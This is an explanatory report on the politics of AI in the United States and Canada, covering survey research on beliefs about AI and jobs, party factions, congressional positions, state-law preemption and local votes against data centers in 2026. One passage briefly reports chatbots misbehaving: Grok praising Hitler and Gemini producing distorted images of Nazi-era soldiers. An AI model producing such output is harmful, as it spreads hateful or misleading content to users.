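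YouGov surveyed 6,056 people for the study, 3,025 in the United States and 3,031 in Canada, between November 16 and 27, 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that had adopted this kind of AI. They then answered eight questions about the consequences for the company's profits and sales, the quality and price of its products, and its workers' skills, wages, jobs and inequality.

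The researchers used latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden types of respondent from their answers. If people who expect AI to lower wages also tend to expect worse products, an analyst can test whether a mix of types would produce that pattern, such as pessimists who usually expect both and optimists who usually expect neither. Within each type, one answer should not help predict the others. Software estimates each type's size and typical answers, and each person's probability of belonging to it. The analyst chooses the number of types and names them. Borwein and colleagues chose four because adding more improved the fit by less and less.

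| Type | Share | What they expect from AI | More common among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, wages and hiring fall, and products get worse and more expensive | Women, middle-aged, White and rural people |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls | Men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban people |
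| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Older women with low education and income |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to the economy | Few distinctive groups |

Among Americans, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. Participants also chose up to three policy measures from a list of ten. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Substituters were more supportive than Complementers of taxing and regulating AI and of reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers, while Complementers were more supportive of education and retraining.

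These results conflict less than they seem to with the small party gaps in general concern about AI. The fieldwork dates from 2023, when Pew also found Republicans more concerned than Democrats. Both surveys predate Trump's return to office and his alliance with the industry. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which uses daily polling, dates the turning point to December 2024, when Republicans' average support for developing AI rose above Democrats'. That was a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and the paper raises the possibility that people support powerful new technologies more when their party is in power.

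The two kinds of question also measure different things. Complementers tended to expect higher prices and less hiring, so a Complementer could easily tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited. Even when the link between belief and vote is statistically significant, both parties can include many people of every type. Borwein and colleagues stress that many Republican voters see AI as a replacement for workers, and they call AI's partisan meaning "far from settled".

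The study can't show that beliefs about AI changed anyone's vote. Participants reported their 2020 votes, which they had cast two years before ChatGPT appeared. Complementers were also more often urban, Black or university-educated, and those groups already leaned Democratic. The sample came from YouGov's volunteer panel and the researchers did not weight it to match the population, so the sizes of the four types are approximate.

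The Canadian half of the survey suggests that the belief doesn't naturally belong to one side. Canadian Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with roots in the unions, and less likely to have voted for the centrist Liberals. The same fear for workers went with a vote for the right in one country and for the left in the other. Magistro is now leading a follow-up in the United States to test whether the beliefs change with party or with exposure. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes the project's four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months.

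### Age, sex, education and income

Several personal characteristics predict attitudes to AI at least as well as party does. The table shows differences in percentage points from the February 2026 Pew survey, calculated as the first group's figure minus the second's. Pew classes a family of three as upper-income above about $155,600 a year and lower-income below about $51,900.

| Answer | Republicans minus Democrats | Men minus women | Under 30 minus 65 and over | Upper minus lower income |
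|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots | −1 | +3 | +43 | +25 |
| Expects AI to harm society | −6 | −7 | +13 | −7 |
| Expects AI to benefit society | +5 | +11 | −1 | +9 |
| Expects AI to harm them personally | −4 | −6 | +9 | −8 |
| Expects AI to benefit them personally | +4 | +12 | +3 | +17 |

The last two columns compare only the ends of a range, which makes those differences look large next to the party gap. Sex is the fairer comparison because men and women, like the two parties, each make up roughly half the public. The difference between men and women is wider than the party gap in every row, though only slightly for expected harm. On personal benefit, 29% of men and 17% of women were hopeful. Sex accounts for about 2% of the variation in those answers and party for about 0.2%, so neither is much use for predicting what a particular person thinks.

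Young adults are the heaviest users of AI and the most pessimistic about it. Part of the age gap in pessimism comes from older people's uncertainty, since 21% of those aged 65 and over were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. When people who were unsure are excluded, the gap in the share expecting harm to society shrinks from 13 points to about 8. McClain and Park found in the summer of 2026 that jobs were a large part of young adults' worry. A later Pew report by Gottfried, Anderson and Park found that by October young adults were also driving the rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

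The Harris Poll asked about work, and worry did not rise or fall steadily with age. In the figures Axios published, 42% of Gen Z, the youngest adults, thought AI would damage the work and pay of people like themselves, compared with 33% of millennials, 39% of Gen X and 37% of baby boomers. The widest gap between generations, 9 points, was about the same as the 8-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the same poll. Age can explain very little of the party gap, although Axios suggests that Democrats are more worried partly because young voters lean left. Even if Gen Z made up 30% of Democrats and only 10% of Republicans, which would be an extreme difference, that would add only about 1 point to the party gap, because Gen Z is only about 6 points more worried than the average of the other generations.

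Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed to AI, yet well-paid people are the most hopeful about it. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 30% expected more harm. In households earning less than $50,000, 59% expected more harm. Perhaps well-paid people expect AI to make them more productive, and have savings to rely on if it goes badly. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports a similar difference between 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought AI would complement workers, while the public was more likely to think it would replace them, and the difference remained after adjusting for the makeup of the two groups.

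The evidence on education is mixed. Graduates were more likely to be Complementers in 2023, but Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates worried most about losing jobs to AI. Half of them used AI tools regularly. Graduates may believe that AI makes them better at their work and also that it will leave less of that work for people.

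Each party includes groups on both sides of these differences. Young people and women lean Democratic and tend to dislike AI, but the party also has well-paid professionals who expect to benefit from it. Asian Americans also lean Democratic, and they are the only racial or ethnic group in the Pew survey in which more people expect AI to help them personally (41%) than to harm them (20%). Men lean Republican and are less pessimistic, but the party also has many voters without degrees or high incomes. When opposing views within a party partly cancel out, the party averages can be close even though people disagree a good deal.

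### Will AI become a left-wing cause?

Many people predict that AI will hurt educated liberals most and that opposition to it will therefore move to the left. Leicht gives the reasoning in *AI & Jobs*. White-collar jobs are more exposed than manual ones, and junior jobs more than senior ones, so city dwellers and young people have more to lose. Both groups lean Democratic, so Democratic politicians would have more reason than Republicans to promise to protect jobs. Leicht is unsure how much this will matter, because anxiety about job loss usually affects politics more than the number of jobs lost does, and the most exposed workers may not be the most anxious.

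Recent polls on jobs fit the forecast better than polls on AI in general. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned about AI job losses. That 14-point gap is wide for a question about the technology, though party still accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Bloom and Makridis found no reliable party difference through 2025 in how workers saw their own risk of displacement, but found a difference of 4.2 points in the first quarter of 2026.

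However, their result fits poorly with the forecast's explanation. Democrats already held more of the exposed jobs in 2025, when the parties saw the same risk. Differences in education and occupation explain who uses AI, but not the new difference in fear. If exposure were the cause, Democrats and Republicans in similar jobs should be about equally afraid. Better AI may have alarmed Democrats more, or Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans. Opposing AI could still become a left-wing cause, but what people hear about AI would then matter as much as what it does to their jobs.

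Democrats would not necessarily gain from the anger of exposed workers, either. The Brookings study called Democratic-run, highly exposed counties "hotbeds for some of the AI era's most agitated voters" (quoted in a second Fortune article, 2026). That anger might help Democrats while Republicans control Washington. But Democrats govern many of the places where the job losses would come, so any anger at local leaders would fall on them.

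Republican leaders have a different difficulty, because they promote AI while many in their base expect it to replace workers. Borwein and colleagues think the party could eventually turn that fear toward immigration. Something similar happened with earlier automation, which mainly affected middle-skilled workers in routine jobs. Populist parties, which present politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-serving elite, said little about the machines and blamed trade, offshoring and migrants for the lost work.

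## Why party leaders give their voters mixed signals

Neither party has settled its argument about AI, so loyal supporters have more than one line to follow. Republican voters can hear Trump praise the AI industry and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, attack it in the same week. Democratic voters can hear Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator who sits as an independent but usually votes with the Democrats, call for a halt to building data centers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) notes that Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor of Michigan, has pushed back against blanket opposition to them. On desegregation, the public divided by party only as one side won the argument among Democrats in Congress.

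### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people trying to shape AI policy into six groups. Kate Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute and works in progressive politics, and her guide gives the most attention to the AI Populists, the faction closest to her own side. The party placements in the table are approximate; the Tech Right, for instance, also funds friendly Democrats.

| Faction | Main belief or concern | Nearest party |
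|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI brings abundance, regulation protects established companies and helps China, and one federal law should override state laws | Republican |
| MAGA Populists | Big Tech has too much power, children need protection, and data centers burden the places that host them | Republican |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading companies need binding rules now | Both |
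| Pragmatists | Influence over the text of bills matters more than campaigning | Both |
| AI Ethics | AI systems already in use are biased and discriminate | Democratic |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Democratic |

Trump's most committed supporters are known as MAGA, after his slogan "Make America Great Again". They and the Tech Right both backed him in 2024, but the two groups are now fighting over preemption and surveillance.

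The factions also use the same words for different things. Gage's *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, points out that "safety" can mean preventing human extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, while the Tech Right often hears it as a cover for companies that want rules to shut out competitors. "Accountability" can mean technical tests of AI models or antitrust cases against their makers. A senator who calls for safe and accountable AI therefore tells voters very little about which policies he or she supports.

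Allied groups disagree too. Building trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while two unions of teachers and professors fund a campaign group that opposes the industry. The president of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, once supported Sanders and has grown closer to Trump. He wants a human safety driver in every robotaxi, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Some online child-safety groups would require companies to check users' ages, but others think that would make everyone show identification to use the internet.

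In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders maps these disagreements by dividing each party into supporters and opponents of AI. He counts Sanders, Senator Elizabeth Warren and several unions as Democratic opponents, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the investor Reid Hoffman as Democratic supporters. Among Republicans, the opponents include Hawley, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and the supporters include Vice President JD Vance, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI.

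Some politicians are hard to classify as for or against AI. Saunders lists Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, as pro-AI, citing his bill for an AI dividend. But Bores also wrote New York's AI safety law, and when he ran for Congress in 2026, a super PAC allied with the Tech Right spent $8.2 million against him. (A super PAC is a group that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Bores wants AI to develop under rules and its profits to be shared, which a voter could reasonably see as either friendly or hostile to AI.

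### Sanders and Bannon

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes it as an all-day event to press Congress to act faster on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of AI, organized it. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, had been joking about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" since at least April, when Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quoted him.

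Sanders objects to AI because of its effect on workers. He expects companies to replace both manual and office workers with AI and robots, and he expects the owners to keep the gains. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that, at an event with union leaders, he asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. On this view, the government should slow the technology down until it has a plan, and stopping the construction of data centers is one way to do that. Others on the left make the same demand because data centers use so much power and water, or because they worry about inequality. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed a tax on AI. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, he warns that AI "may make a few billionaires richer" while millions lose their jobs.

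Bannon approaches AI from concern for nation and religion and from distrust of Silicon Valley. His program, *War Room*, has long employed an editor to cover transhumanism, the project of enhancing people with technology or merging them with machines, which many religious conservatives regard as an offense against human nature. Others on the right are concerned first with the family. Blackburn has written bills to protect children online, and parents can want limits on chatbots without holding any theory of capitalism. Rural conservatives may object that a distant company is taking their town's land, water and electricity. Catholics have had another reason for concern since Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, that warned of AI's use for domination. Saunders notes that the encyclical is awkward for Vance, a Catholic who has argued for developing AI quickly.

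Different objections to AI lead to different laws. An age limit could satisfy a conservative who objects mainly to chatbots for children, but it would not help a bookkeeper who has been laid off. A tax on AI profits could help the bookkeeper but would not remove the data center from the edge of town. Saunders finds a similar difference between Hawley and Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law under Biden. They attack the technology companies in similar language, but Khan challenged mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on the companies' legal immunity for what users post and on banning TikTok.

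Sanders and Bannon could disagree more sharply over China. In May, Sanders called for progress toward a treaty with China to ban superintelligence. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* defines superintelligence as an artificial mind that is smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Bannon, who has campaigned against the Chinese Communist Party for years, could support a ban at home but still refuse to trust Beijing to honor a treaty.

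The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, treats the populist left and right as a potential governing coalition. It lists policies they might pass together, including moratoriums on data centers, pauses in AI development, limits on children's access and heavy taxes. But the think tank opposes this agenda and has a reason to make the coalition look more united than it is. Few politicians on either side have endorsed the whole list. However, *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Her support put a second prominent senator close to Sanders's position.

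### Whether the left neglected AI

Sanders's interest in superintelligence is also controversial among people who agree with him about billionaires. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) groups him with people who fear that very advanced AI could cause an apocalypse. Others think such warnings help AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are, and would rather talk about the harm AI is doing now.

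This disagreement is behind the complaint that the left dismissed AI for too long and ceded the subject to the companies and the right. The complaint has some merit. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, Gage was still describing the progressive movement's "accountability wing" as "arriving in AI politics". But Democrats in Congress paid attention to AI earlier than Republicans did. Grossmann's *Making AI policy* summarizes Heonuk Ha's research on early AI legislation, which found Democrats both more active than Republicans and more positive about promoting the technology. Biden signed his order on AI safety in 2023, and scholars of AI ethics had been documenting biased systems for years before that.

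Roe (2026), in *What Washington says about AGI*, used AI models to find and score public statements by members of Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Few members had taken AGI seriously in public by January 2026, and those who had were not all at one end of the ideological range. The left may have underestimated AI, but most of the right did too.

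Some Democrats think their party has the opposite problem. *Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a report by Dave Vorland, argues that the Biden administration's hostility to technology companies cost it voters. Vorland works for the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group whose partners include technology companies, so he has an interest in the conclusion. Part of his evidence, cited by Saunders, is an August 2024 poll by a Democratic firm. It found that 87% of voters supported action on data security by Khan's Federal Trade Commission, but only 29% supported its suit against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp. People may want protection from a company's conduct without caring much about breaking it up.

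Congressman Ro Khanna, a California progressive who often works with Senator Bernie Sanders, rejects a moratorium on data centers and wants to "steer" AI, according to *‘Slow this thing down’* from Sanders' office. So Democratic voters can hear from their own side that the party has ignored AI, attacked it too much or chosen the wrong way to restrain it.

### The fight over state laws

The alliance of left and right has won its clearest victory against federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Warren and Sanders opposed the moratorium, and so did Bannon, Hawley, the libertarian Republican senator Rand Paul and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell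 and Ed Markey, sponsored the amendment with two Republicans, Blackburn and Susan Collins.

That result exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium, also voted to remove it once he had lost. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* observes that the plan had drawn so much criticism that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice but to drop it. The vote shows that supporting a moratorium was politically damaging in the summer of 2025, but many senators who voted against it were still willing to limit state laws in other ways.

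Republican leaders soon tried again. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that the leaders were circulating new language they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. That attempt also failed. In December, Trump signed the order that told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not require a vote in Congress.

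Such an order is weaker than a statute. A president can't create a federal law alone, so the government has to persuade judges that a state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. It has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

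Preempting state AI laws gained a Democratic sponsor in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed national safety rules in return for three years of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft could still appeal to Democrats who would accept limits on the states in exchange for federal rules, which the 2025 moratorium had not offered.

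Public alarm in September did not end the deadlock. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, urged congressional leaders to allow a vote on their own AI bill. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

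Democrats won both chambers in those elections and will take control in January 2027. Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must still get past a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Smith thinks in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that a federal standard is possible, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after Democrats take control. States can keep regulating for now, unless a court stops them.

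### Counting positions in Congress

Well-known dissenters like Hawley may not be typical of their parties. Newsweek tried to measure everyone in Congress with its AI Policy Scorecard, which rates 537 members from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the scores draw on voting records, sponsored bills and public statements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. On the fifth topic, data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

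That 1.67-point difference is 42% of the scale's range. On national security, which includes competition with China, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, a gap of half a point, or about 12% of the range. Members of both parties thus lean toward boosting AI when the subject is China, but they differ over whether to build the data centers that the competition requires.

Averages also don't show how much members of the same party disagree. A party would average 3 whether all its members were moderates or half were extreme skeptics and half extreme boosters. The scores depend on judgments too, such as how much a speech counts against a vote, or whether a bill on children's chatbots makes its sponsor a skeptic. Members who have said little about AI are especially hard to place, and if they receive middling scores, they pull both parties' averages toward the center. Newsweek's article also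 miscalculates two senators out of five as 60%.

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reached a different conclusion in June 2026. Its reporter Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members into "positive", "critical" and "mixed" from their statements and bills, then asked every member whether they agreed with their label. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% positive.

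Party accounts for about 30% of the variation in whether these members were positive, by the formula used earlier for polls. Among the public, it never accounted for more than about 5% on any AI question that did not ask people to choose a party. The labels are rough, but politicians still appear to be much more divided by party than their voters. Carmines and Stimson found a similar pattern on race, where Congress divided several years before the public.

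The two counts may conflict less than their headlines do. NOTUS classified only about half of Congress, and people who speak publicly about an issue tend to hold stronger views on it. It also gave each member a single label, so a member who supported safeguards could count as "critical" of AI in general. Newsweek separated the topics and included the quieter members. But the counts still disagree on regulation. It is one of the four topics on which Newsweek found the parties close, while NOTUS found that Democrats wanted more rules and Republicans fewer. Without Newsweek's individual scores, it is hard to say which count is nearer the truth.

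Politicians' reactions to the labels may be more informative than the labels themselves. Mathur first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them to "mixed" after their staff sent anxious messages explaining that the politicians' views were more nuanced. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive about AI. Republicans seem comfortable with their party being associated with AI, while many Democrats don't yet want theirs to be known for opposing it.

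Leicht suggests that Republican politicians can dismiss job losses from AI as a problem for Democratic cities while promising their own voters construction work on data centers. Democratic politicians have few measures to offer that would protect jobs. Campaign money and fear of losing to China also make some Democrats cautious.

A member of Congress's party may also be a poor guide to whether they fear an AI catastrophe. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counts 42 of the 100 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members (about 28%) who have publicly taken catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The AI model Claude assigned the first grades, and Amram checked them for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members.

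### Where AI already has a party color

Republicans gave one part of the AI debate a partisan label in July 2025, when Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on race and gender. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of those models. It does not cover the chatbots people use at home.

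In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had produced racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers. Conservatives took the images as proof of a progressive slant. Several academic studies have also found that leading chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. Liberals got their own example of bias in July 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after his company had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. These quarrels resemble older ones about bias in newspapers and social media, so partisans already know which side to take.

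Supporters of federal preemption have used the same vocabulary in the fight over state laws. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who warned that California and New York would revive "the old Biden administration woke AI playbook" if Congress did not act. This argument presents preemption to Republicans as protection from Democratic states. It has had limited success with politicians like Hawley and Blackburn, who want Republican states to be free to regulate too.

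AI-generated images have become part of Trump's political style. In 2025 he posted a picture of himself as pope and a video of himself flying a jet and dumping brown sludge on protesters. Many of his opponents now associate such images with him, although Newsom's office has used AI pictures to mock him in return.

Trump's closeness to technology executives probably matters more. Several had prominent seats at his inauguration, and Musk had spent about $300 million to help elect him. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that these ties make the companies "very easy enemies" for Democrats. The ties are also awkward for Republicans, because Trump's movement presents itself as a revolt against elites. Schneier argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that Trump's AI order serves economic elites at the expense of populist consumer protection.

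Most of these associations are about who owns AI, who uses it in politics and what chatbots say about politics. A parent's worry about a child using AI for homework has none of these associations. This fits the polls, in which trust in companies and government is more closely tied to party than concern about the technology is.

### A divided industry

Voters can't work out a party position from what the industry wants either, because its leaders disagree. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026), a report on the Pro-Human Assembly, noted that Trump wanted to go faster. Two weeks later, industry leaders signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI. *Media Monitor*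 (2026), a second digest of Newsweek's reporting, reports that he called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

Amodei went further in November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. It also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike Sanders and Warren, he opposes a general pause.

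Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, usually so that established companies can keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can pay for testing more easily than a small one. But Amodei's plan targets the companies with the most advanced models, including his own, and a mandatory wait would take away time they could use to stay ahead. A small company that does not build such models would have little to fear from it.

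The charge of capture doesn't come only from the right. AI Populists also distrust rules that companies help to write, and Gage says that some people in the safety movement consider Anthropic hypocritical while others see it as their best hope. People within the same company can disagree too. Altman supported the call for a slowdown, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the Tech Right's campaign network and an OpenAI employee was the largest donor to a group opposing the industry. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, attribute much of the intensity of that year's campaigns to the industry's own divisions. Fossil fuel companies, by contrast, mostly worked with one party on climate change.

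### Will party conflict absorb AI?

Saunders thinks the mixed signals will not last. He argues that AI will activate old political divisions instead of creating new ones, and predicts that it "will sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did". On this account, Democrats will come to see AI as another question of corporate power and worker protection, and Republicans will come to see it as one of economic freedom or hostile elites.

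A cross-party alliance can last a long time and still fail to keep an issue out of party politics. Trade once had a coalition much like the one at the Pro-Human Assembly. In 1993, the House approved the North American Free Trade Agreement with 132 Republican and 102 Democratic votes. Most Democrats opposed it, along with 43 Republicans and Sanders, then the only independent in the House. Leaders of both parties went on supporting trade agreements for two decades while populists in both opposed them. Then Trump took over the Republican Party as a critic of those agreements, and many Republican voters turned against them during his first campaign.

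Immigration, now among the issues that most divide the parties, followed a similar course. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed a law in 1986 that gave legal status to millions of immigrants, and 14 Republican senators voted in 2013 for a bill with a path to citizenship.

The economist Arnold Kling made Saunders clarify his argument. The headline of *AIPolitics 18* is about AI cutting American politics in two, but Kling replied that AI matters deeply only to college-educated Democrats, who will add it to the causes they already support. In *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, Kling argues that most people take their politics from their social identity. A graduate who feels that AI makes a degree worth less might therefore oppose it as an attack on people like themselves. Kling predicts that anyone who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be booed.

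Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, accepts much of this. He argues that AI does cut across the parties among donors, staff and policy experts, since Hoffman and Sanders are both on the Democratic side and disagree completely about it. Among ordinary voters, he sees unease about AI being added to what each party's supporters already believe, rather than a new division. He also concedes that Kling's explanation has a problem, because older Democrats are more hostile to AI than young graduates, even though AI presumably threatens the graduates' degrees more.

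After Trump returned to office, the parties' trust in government and AI companies shifted in ways that support absorption. The NOTUS count also supports it, since most of the members covered took the side their party's record on regulation would suggest. If Congress leads and voters follow, these could be the first stages of an ordinary partisan division.

Voters' behavior is harder to fit into the argument. Absorption should have led Republicans in the Demand Progress survey to apply their party's usual view of business regulation to AI, but many did not. They may not have made the connection yet, or they may have made it and decided that AI was different. If they decided AI was different, clearer cues would move them less.

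Saunders's own research gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. He and Alan Abramowitz have long argued that voters sorted themselves into parties by recognizing which one shared their views, as well as by following leaders. If they are right, a Republican who fears AI will not automatically adopt Trump's enthusiasm. Such a voter might ignore the party's position or support a different Republican in the next primary.

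Saunders recognizes that the theory also needs a result that would count against it. He names two shocks that could spread the conflict from elites to voters: a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, or a much wider revolt against data centers. If either happens and voters still don't divide over AI within an election or two, he says, the supposed fracture was only a quarrel among donors. That outcome would test his claim about a new division better than it would test absorption. A party gap that stayed near zero even after AI had become important to how people vote would count against absorption.

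Saunders expected Republicans to feel the anger about data centers first, because much of the early opposition came from rural, conservative places. But Republican politicians scored well above Democrats in support for data centers, the one topic where Newsweek found the parties far apart. This left Democrats free to campaign on a grievance that many Republican voters shared.

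## Data centers and the 2026 midterm elections

Data centers gave people a way to act locally on AI, which otherwise seems remote. Residents who object to a data center can go to council meetings, collect signatures and vote, options that parents worried about chatbots mostly lack. In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers.

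### What a data center needs and who decides

Data centers' biggest requirement is electricity. Many of the bans that towns considered in 2026 covered data centers using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 20,000 American homes, and the largest AI sites use many times that. A utility may need new power lines and plants to serve such a customer. It normally recovers the cost through its rates, so households pay part of it unless regulators charge it all to the data center. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists other objections, including water use, the amount of land, and noise from cooling systems and generators. In return, a town can get investment, property tax revenue and jobs, though most of the jobs end when construction does.

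State legislators usually decide on tax breaks for data centers, state regulators oversee electricity rates, and town councils or townships control zoning. Residents rarely get a direct vote on rates or tax breaks, but in many places they can force one on zoning, so zoning votes attract complaints about all three.

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents filed 1,529 signatures the next month. They needed 1,122 valid ones, or 35% of the local turnout in the last election for governor (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but the referendum went ahead. About 80% of voters voted to overturn the rezoning, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) by Alex Lundry, who built a tracker of the local measures for the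 research firm Redbud Consulting.

People oppose data centers for many reasons, few of which belong to one party and many of which have little to do with AI. A conservative farmer and a progressive environmentalist, for example, could both object to losing groundwater to a data center, whether or not it runs AI. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October in a poll funded by OpenAI. The most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). When University of Massachusetts pollsters let people explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years.

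In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, Newsweek reports. Opposition is stronger among Democrats, but most Republicans share it. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the Massachusetts pollsters, puts opposition in August at 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans. In the CBS News exit poll, the figures were 87%, 78% and 62%.

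The party gap was −24 points in the first poll and −25 in the second, so party accounts for about 6% and 8% of the variation in the two parties' answers. Both shares are small, but they are larger than those for concern about AI or trust in governments to regulate it. Trump may be part of the reason, having written in August that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Even so, more than half of Republicans opposed a data center near them.

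Opposition also weakens with distance. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. That makes it harder to win support for a national ban than for a local one. In 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democratic representative from New York, introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards. A local ban leaves other towns free to accept a data center, but the bill would have blocked new ones even in places that wanted the investment. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, made much the same objection at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

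### The local measures

In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first place in the country to adopt a measure aimed at limiting data centers, according to Pluribus News' *Data center opposition spurs local ballot measures*. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban that future city councils cannot overturn. By November, Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, had counted 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40.

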